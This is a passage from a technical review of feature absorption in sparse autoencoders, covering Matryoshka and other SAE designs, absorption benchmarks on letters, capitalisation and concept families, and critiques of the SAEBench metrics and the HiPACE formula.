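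To look for hedging in real models, the three researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. An old latent that had included part of a missing feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions. Absorption can't explain such a shift, because it doesn't change the parent latent's decoder vector. The shift was far larger at widths of 4,096 and below, but still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a new latent fired on style sheet links in web pages, and the old latent that changed most tracked "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

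The innermost level in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is severe. The absorption score can miss this problem, because a latent for words starting with S still fires on those words when some of another feature is mixed in, and so can have a perfect score. A low score for a Matryoshka SAE is therefore good evidence that its general latents rarely fail to fire when they should, but little evidence about whether other features are mixed into them.

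The proposed remedy is a "balance Matryoshka" SAE, which multiplies each level's loss by a weight so that the inner levels count less. With all the inner weights at zero, it is an ordinary SAE, which absorbs, and with equal weights at every level it is a standard Matryoshka SAE, which hedges. Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the two errors can cancel. In a toy model with three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect result. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one.

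On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, five levels and an L0 of 40, using ten random starts for each setting. Multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards worked best overall. This made the innermost level, with 128 latents, count about a third as much as the outermost. These SAEs still did well on the full absorption score. They beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting, on detecting concepts with a single latent and on switching off one concept without disturbing others. On a closely related test of removing unwanted concepts, heavier inner weights worked better, and the researchers could not explain why.

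Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights but rejected them because absorption got worse. They had set each level's weight by the number of latents it adds, which roughly halves the weight at each step inwards with their usual five levels. A factor of 0.75 reduces the weight much less at each step, so the two results are compatible.

### The score as a routine test

By late 2025, researchers were reporting absorption scores for changes that had little to do with hierarchies. Gupte and colleagues, for example, used the metric to check SAEs on a compressed model. Other teams used it to support new SAE designs, some more convincingly than others.

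*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) lets latents take negative values. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest positive activations, so it needs one latent for "male" and another for "female". An AbsTopK SAE keeps the k activations furthest from zero in either direction, so one latent can represent both concepts with opposite signs. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, it beat TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on absorption and on the other tasks. The paper reports absorption as 1 minus the score, but its main text does not specify whether that score is the absorption fraction or the full absorption score.

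It's unclear why this change should reduce absorption. "Short" and "starts with S" are not opposites, and keeping the S latent inactive on "short" means one fewer active latent whether or not latents can go negative. The scoring rule may account for some of the improvement. A latent whose decoder points away from S adds to the S signal when its activation is negative. The stricter SAEBench rule and the full absorption score both require an absorber's decoder to point towards S, so they would miss this latent however much of the S signal it supplied. Unless Zhu and colleagues adapted the test for negative activations, their results could understate absorption in their SAEs.

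Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) build on the Matryoshka design in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. SAEs trained separately on the same model often learn different latents, and Martin-Linares and Ling wanted a small set they could reuse. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, estimated how much each of its most general latents affected the language model's predictions, and kept the smallest group that accounted for 90% of the total effect. Then they trained a new SAE around that group, keeping only the group's encoder directions fixed. They ran seven rounds of this process, and 197 latents survived the last two selections.

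They used these 197 latents as the core of new SAEs with a width of about 65,000 and compared these SAEs with Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The new SAEs did better than the standard Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and on a test of changing one fact about a city or person without changing others. But at the lowest L0 values, the latents became much harder to describe. Martin-Linares and Ling call the absorption result a SAEBench metric but don't say which version it is.

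Their main comparison also shows how hard it is to match L0. The core latents do not count towards the limit on active latents, and the limit for the rest barely drops, from a target of 320 to 319. Core latents that fire therefore add almost their full number to L0, and exempting a general latent from the limit reduces the pressure on it to stay inactive. Martin-Linares and Ling plot their results against the measured L0, which includes the core. They also trained a version in which the core latents count towards the same limit as the others. Its results followed similar overall trends, so the exemption is probably not the main source of the improvement.

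## Tests and criticisms of the measure

Nearly all of these absorption scores come from one task, naming the first letter of a word. When the 2024 team summarised its work on a forum, one reader worried that spelling was an odd edge case and might not be representative. The reader was somewhat reassured that SAEs had learned first-letter latents without being specifically trained to, but wanted to know which other features would make good tests.

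One reply predicted absorption wherever a common feature occurs together with rarer ones. A latent for nouns would probably fail to fire on "dogs" and "cats" if those words had their own latents, though the reply added that this would need testing. Another reply pointed out that researchers at Anthropic had already seen latents fail to fire on prompts where their apparent meaning applied. Even in the spelling task, absorbing latents were not always specific to one word. The team had found one that fired on "assistance" and weakly on "help", and it had absorbed the features for both A and H.

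Research on new SAE designs has mostly measured absorption with first letters. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, proposes an SAE that learns hierarchies of features but still uses first letters to measure absorption. Two projects in 2026 applied the scores to other features.

### Last letters and capital letters

In August 2026, Dvořák measured absorption for first and last letters on Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For first letters, the rate fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445, which matches the earlier trend. The curve for last letters had the same shape, with rates similar to those for first letters at low L0 and higher at medium and high L0. Absorption is therefore not limited to first letters, although both tasks involve spelling.

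Dvořák then tried properties that do not depend on one particular letter, including whether a word is capitalised, whether it is all in capitals and whether it has a common suffix. Only the test for capitalised words had enough tokens for a useful result, as the others had between 9 and 33.

Dvořák compared two measures of absorption for capitalisation. The ablation measure follows the 2024 approach. The projection measure uses each latent's share of the probe direction to identify one dominant latent outside the main set. Dvořák calls this the SAEBench standard, but unlike the absorption fraction, it gives no partial credit and does not add up the contributions of several absorbing latents. It also uses a dominance ratio of 3, which presumably means the top latent must contribute three times as much as the next.

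For capitalisation, the projection measure flagged 12% of 130 tokens (about 16), compared with 3% (about 4) when a random direction replaced the probe, so the excess is probably real but small. For spelling, the same measure flagged 53% of tokens. The ablation measure found no absorption of capitalisation in any of the 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B or the 273 on Gemma-2-9B.

Zero absorption could mean that the model cannot do the task or that ablation does not work at that layer, so Dvořák checked both. Gemma-2-9B judged capitalisation correctly 91% of the time, and the ablation measure gave 4.5% for spelling at the same layer and L0. Dvořák also weakened the spelling prompts, using fewer or corrupted examples, until accuracy on first letters fell to about 90%, and spelling absorption was still 1.7% to 3.5%. At those rates, 273 tokens should have produced roughly 5 to 10 cases.

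These checks also showed a weakness in the ablation measure. Its absorption rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as accuracy on first letters rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection measure stayed at about 60%. A difference in the 2024 rate between two language models could therefore partly reflect how well each one spells.

### Two readings of the disagreement

Dvořák concludes that the projection measure over-reports absorption. Capitalisation is common and strongly correlated with other features, so a 16,000-latent SAE may spread it over several latents, as in feature hedging. One latent can then stand out because of the geometry, even if the model does not rely on it.

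But spreading could also hide real absorption from the ablation measure, which counts a token only if one latent has a clearly larger effect than the others. The model might also copy capitalisation to the end of the prompt at an earlier layer than it copies the first letter, which the spelling check would not reveal.

The first reading fits the 16 flagged tokens better. One latent dominated the projection on those tokens, so the effect of removing it should have stood out if the model was using the probe's direction. However, the two measures used different numbers of tokens, so the published rates cannot be compared token by token. Removing several latents together would be a more direct test, but Dvořák's post does not report one.

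This is one researcher's post, although the code and a longer technical report are public. Dvořák acknowledges that the effects are close to zero, that only one property had enough data and that all the SAEs came from one family. The post contains no example of a flagged absorption misleading someone in practice. Dvořák planned to add a second property and a TopK or Matryoshka SAE, but no follow-up seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

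### Concept families

Dalili and Mahdavi moved further from spelling with a subspace-aware SAE, which replaces single latents with groups of decoder vectors that switch on and off together. A group can represent a concept that needs more than one dimension, such as the months of the year, which form a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral-7B.

To test the design, they extended the benchmark to ten concept families: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Each family has 4 to 16 members. They trained a probe to recognise any member of a family in ordinary text, using activations from GPT-2 Small, and kept the thresholds from the first-letter test. These are the results for SAEs with 24,576 decoder vectors and an L0 of 120, averaged over three random seeds:

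| SAE | Letters: average fraction | Letters: full absorption | Families: average fraction | Families: full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 25.0% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 29.6% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 35.0% | 46.4% | 25.2% |
| Subspace-aware | 11.3% | 8.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |

The scores for families are far from zero, which supports the prediction that absorption is not limited to spelling. Among the three standard designs, Matryoshka has the highest absorption fraction on letters but the lowest on families. Its lead on families is not very secure, because the TopK figure has a standard deviation of 18 points, and at an L0 of 240 the Matryoshka SAE does worse than TopK on families too.

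The subspace-aware SAE does best in every column, but the family test counts a group of six decoder vectors as one unit, while a standard latent has only one vector. With groups of two, its average fraction on families rises from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka result. The letter test scores each vector separately, so this advantage does not apply there. The subspace-aware SAE's reconstructions are also slightly less accurate, and its groups are harder to describe than ordinary latents.

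More basically, the family score can count feature splitting as absorption. Suppose an SAE has no general latent for countries but has a perfect latent, with no unexpected gaps, for each of 16 equally common countries. If the limit of ten main latents for letters also applies to families, the procedure selects ten of the country latents, since each raises F1 by more than 0.03. The other six countries then count as misses, and their latents look like absorbers. If those latents point clearly towards the probe, the full absorption score is 6/16, or 37.5%. Some of the high scores for families could come from this kind of splitting.

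### Dependence on the language model

Even on first letters, the GPT-2 results contradict the earlier ones. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, and absorption fell as L0 rose. On GPT-2 Small, the Matryoshka SAEs of this width had the highest average absorption fraction at all three L0 values, and that fraction rose from 17.9% at an L0 of 60 to 52.1% at 240. BatchTopK's fraction also rose, from 9.1% to 32.4%.

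Karvonen and colleagues also found that results depended on the language model. Reconstruction followed the same trends on Pythia-160M as on Gemma-2-2B, but the tests that use labelled concepts, including absorption, gave substantially different patterns. They attribute this to small models representing concepts such as spelling and professions too weakly, so they relied on Gemma-2-2B for their main comparisons.

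GPT-2 Small also has relatively few parameters, about 124 million, so the same explanation may apply. Chance overlap could also play a larger part, because the model's activations have only 768 dimensions. About one random direction in four would pass the full score's cosine threshold of 0.025, compared with one in nine for Gemma-2-2B. The requirement that an absorber supply 40% of the projection should remove most of these. Whatever the cause, a design that does well on one language model may not do well on another.

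### Dependence on the probe and labels

Both scores depend on the probe having found the right direction. They exclude tokens the probe gets wrong, and Dalili and Mahdavi also drop any letter with a probe F1 of 0.6 or lower. The scores therefore provide little information about features the model represents weakly. If a feature needs several dimensions, as the months seem to, a single probe direction can capture only part of it.

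The probe might also learn information about particular words. The vocabulary contains variants such as "short" and "SHORT", and if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, part of the probe's "S" direction could reflect the word instead of its first letter. A latent for "short" would then look more like an absorber than it is. How much this affects the scores is unknown.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measures absorption without a probe, using only labels and activations. It compares the tokens on which latents fire with the tokens that have each label. A letter is the parent concept, and a two-letter prefix such as "st" is a child. The method doesn't assume that a feature is a single direction, but it still needs labels and uses letters.

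The same work illustrates why a low absorption score can be misleading. At an L0 of 640, the top latent for a letter fired on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. A latent that fires this widely will rarely miss its own letter.

*Looking for feature absorption automatically* tried to find absorption without labels by searching for pairs of latents that never fire together but have similar effects on a later SAE. A "short" latent and an S latent that fails to fire on "short" should be such a pair, since both write the S direction.

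The method did not work on Gemma-2-2B. Some of the pairs it found were unrelated, and others turned out to fire together on new prompts. Some pairs consisted of two single-word latents, such as hypothetical latents for "Barack" and "Obama", which never fire on the same token but naturally have similar effects. Convincing examples of absorption appeared among both the highest and the lowest scores. In principle, the method also cannot detect absorption if the later SAE has absorbed the same feature in the same way.

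### The 2026 audit of SAEBench

Researchers comparing two SAEs also need to know how much a score varies by chance and whether it tracks real quality. David Chanin, who led the 2024 work on absorption, examined both questions for six SAEBench tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality. The paper therefore gives no figures for that score's random variation, its agreement with known features or its ability to tell similar SAEs apart.

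Two of the tests did badly. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the latents for one concept leaves related concepts intact. When Chanin switched off 500 latents at a time, both scores got worse as the SAEs trained. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal at its standard setting gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

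The most reliable test involves training simple classifiers on a few latents across 113 datasets. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% between random seeds, but even this test was poor at distinguishing four versions of the Matryoshka design. Only 7 of 34 metrics could distinguish them with confidence, and 4 of those measured reconstruction.

These results matter for absorption even though the audit did not cover it. Karvonen and colleagues singled out absorption and spurious correlation removal as tests that showed clear differences between designs. Spurious correlation removal has now failed basic checks, so clear differences between designs are not enough to show that the absorption score is sound.

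Dalili and Mahdavi's results give a rough idea of how much the metric varies at random. At a width of 24,576, the standard deviation of the average fraction over three seeds was between 0.2 and 3.5 points for letters and between 1.4 and 18 points for families. A difference of a few points between two individual SAEs may therefore be noise, especially for families.

Chanin's artificial data would also be good for testing the absorption score. It contains 16,384 known features, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is. Earlier experiments with known features, such as the toy models in *Feature Hedging* and the feature tree that Bussmann and colleagues used, compared latents directly with the true features, so they don't show whether the SAEBench score is accurate. No one seems to have published a test of its accuracy.

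### HiPACE and a different kind of absorption

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, offer a formula for when absorption should occur, but they use the word for something else. In their model, several children of one parent can be active at once, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear" under "fruit". Each child's direction is the parent direction plus α times a direction of its own. Every active latent costs λ. When k children are active, an SAE can represent them in two simple ways:

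- with one latent for each child, which gives no error and costs λk in total;
- with a single parent latent, which gives an error of α²k and costs α²k + λ in total.

The parent latent is cheaper when λ is above the boundary

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

With three active children and α² = 0.25, the boundary is at λ = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.90 with the child latents and 1.05 with the parent latent. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.50 and 1.25, so the parent latent gives the lower loss.

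In the 2024 account, a child's latent takes over part of the parent latent's function, and the reconstruction stays perfect. In HiPACE, the parent's latent replaces the children's latents, and the details that distinguish the children are lost. The formula does not cover the "short" example, because a token is only one word. With k = 1, using the parent latent always gives a loss α² higher than using the child latent, so the parent latent is never chosen.

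Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their theorem does not predict the kind of absorption described in 2024. They link that kind to L1 training, although Chanin and colleagues also found it in TopK SAEs.

On artificial data, the switch to the parent latent came within 15% of the point the formula predicted in all 30 settings. This mainly confirms the arithmetic, because the test calculated the loss for each option without training an SAE. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, 12 of 16 switched close to the predicted point. The other four kept a mixture of parent and child latents.

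The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on 50 word families in Pythia-160M. They measured how often the same latent was the most active across a family's words, and predicted that this would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the boundary. The observed correlation was +0.41, and family size explained much of it.

They then developed a new measure on the same model to compare how closely the SAE's decoder vectors match the parent and child directions. With the method fixed, they tested it on new word families and found correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Random groupings of words did not reproduce these correlations. This is reasonable evidence that the decoder vectors reflect word families, but it supports the formula only indirectly, because the researchers had to use family size in place of the number of active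 children.

In one experiment, adding the parent direction to the model's activations slightly raised the model's preference for the correct category. Adding a child direction had the same effect, so the experiment does not show that the parent direction has a distinct role.
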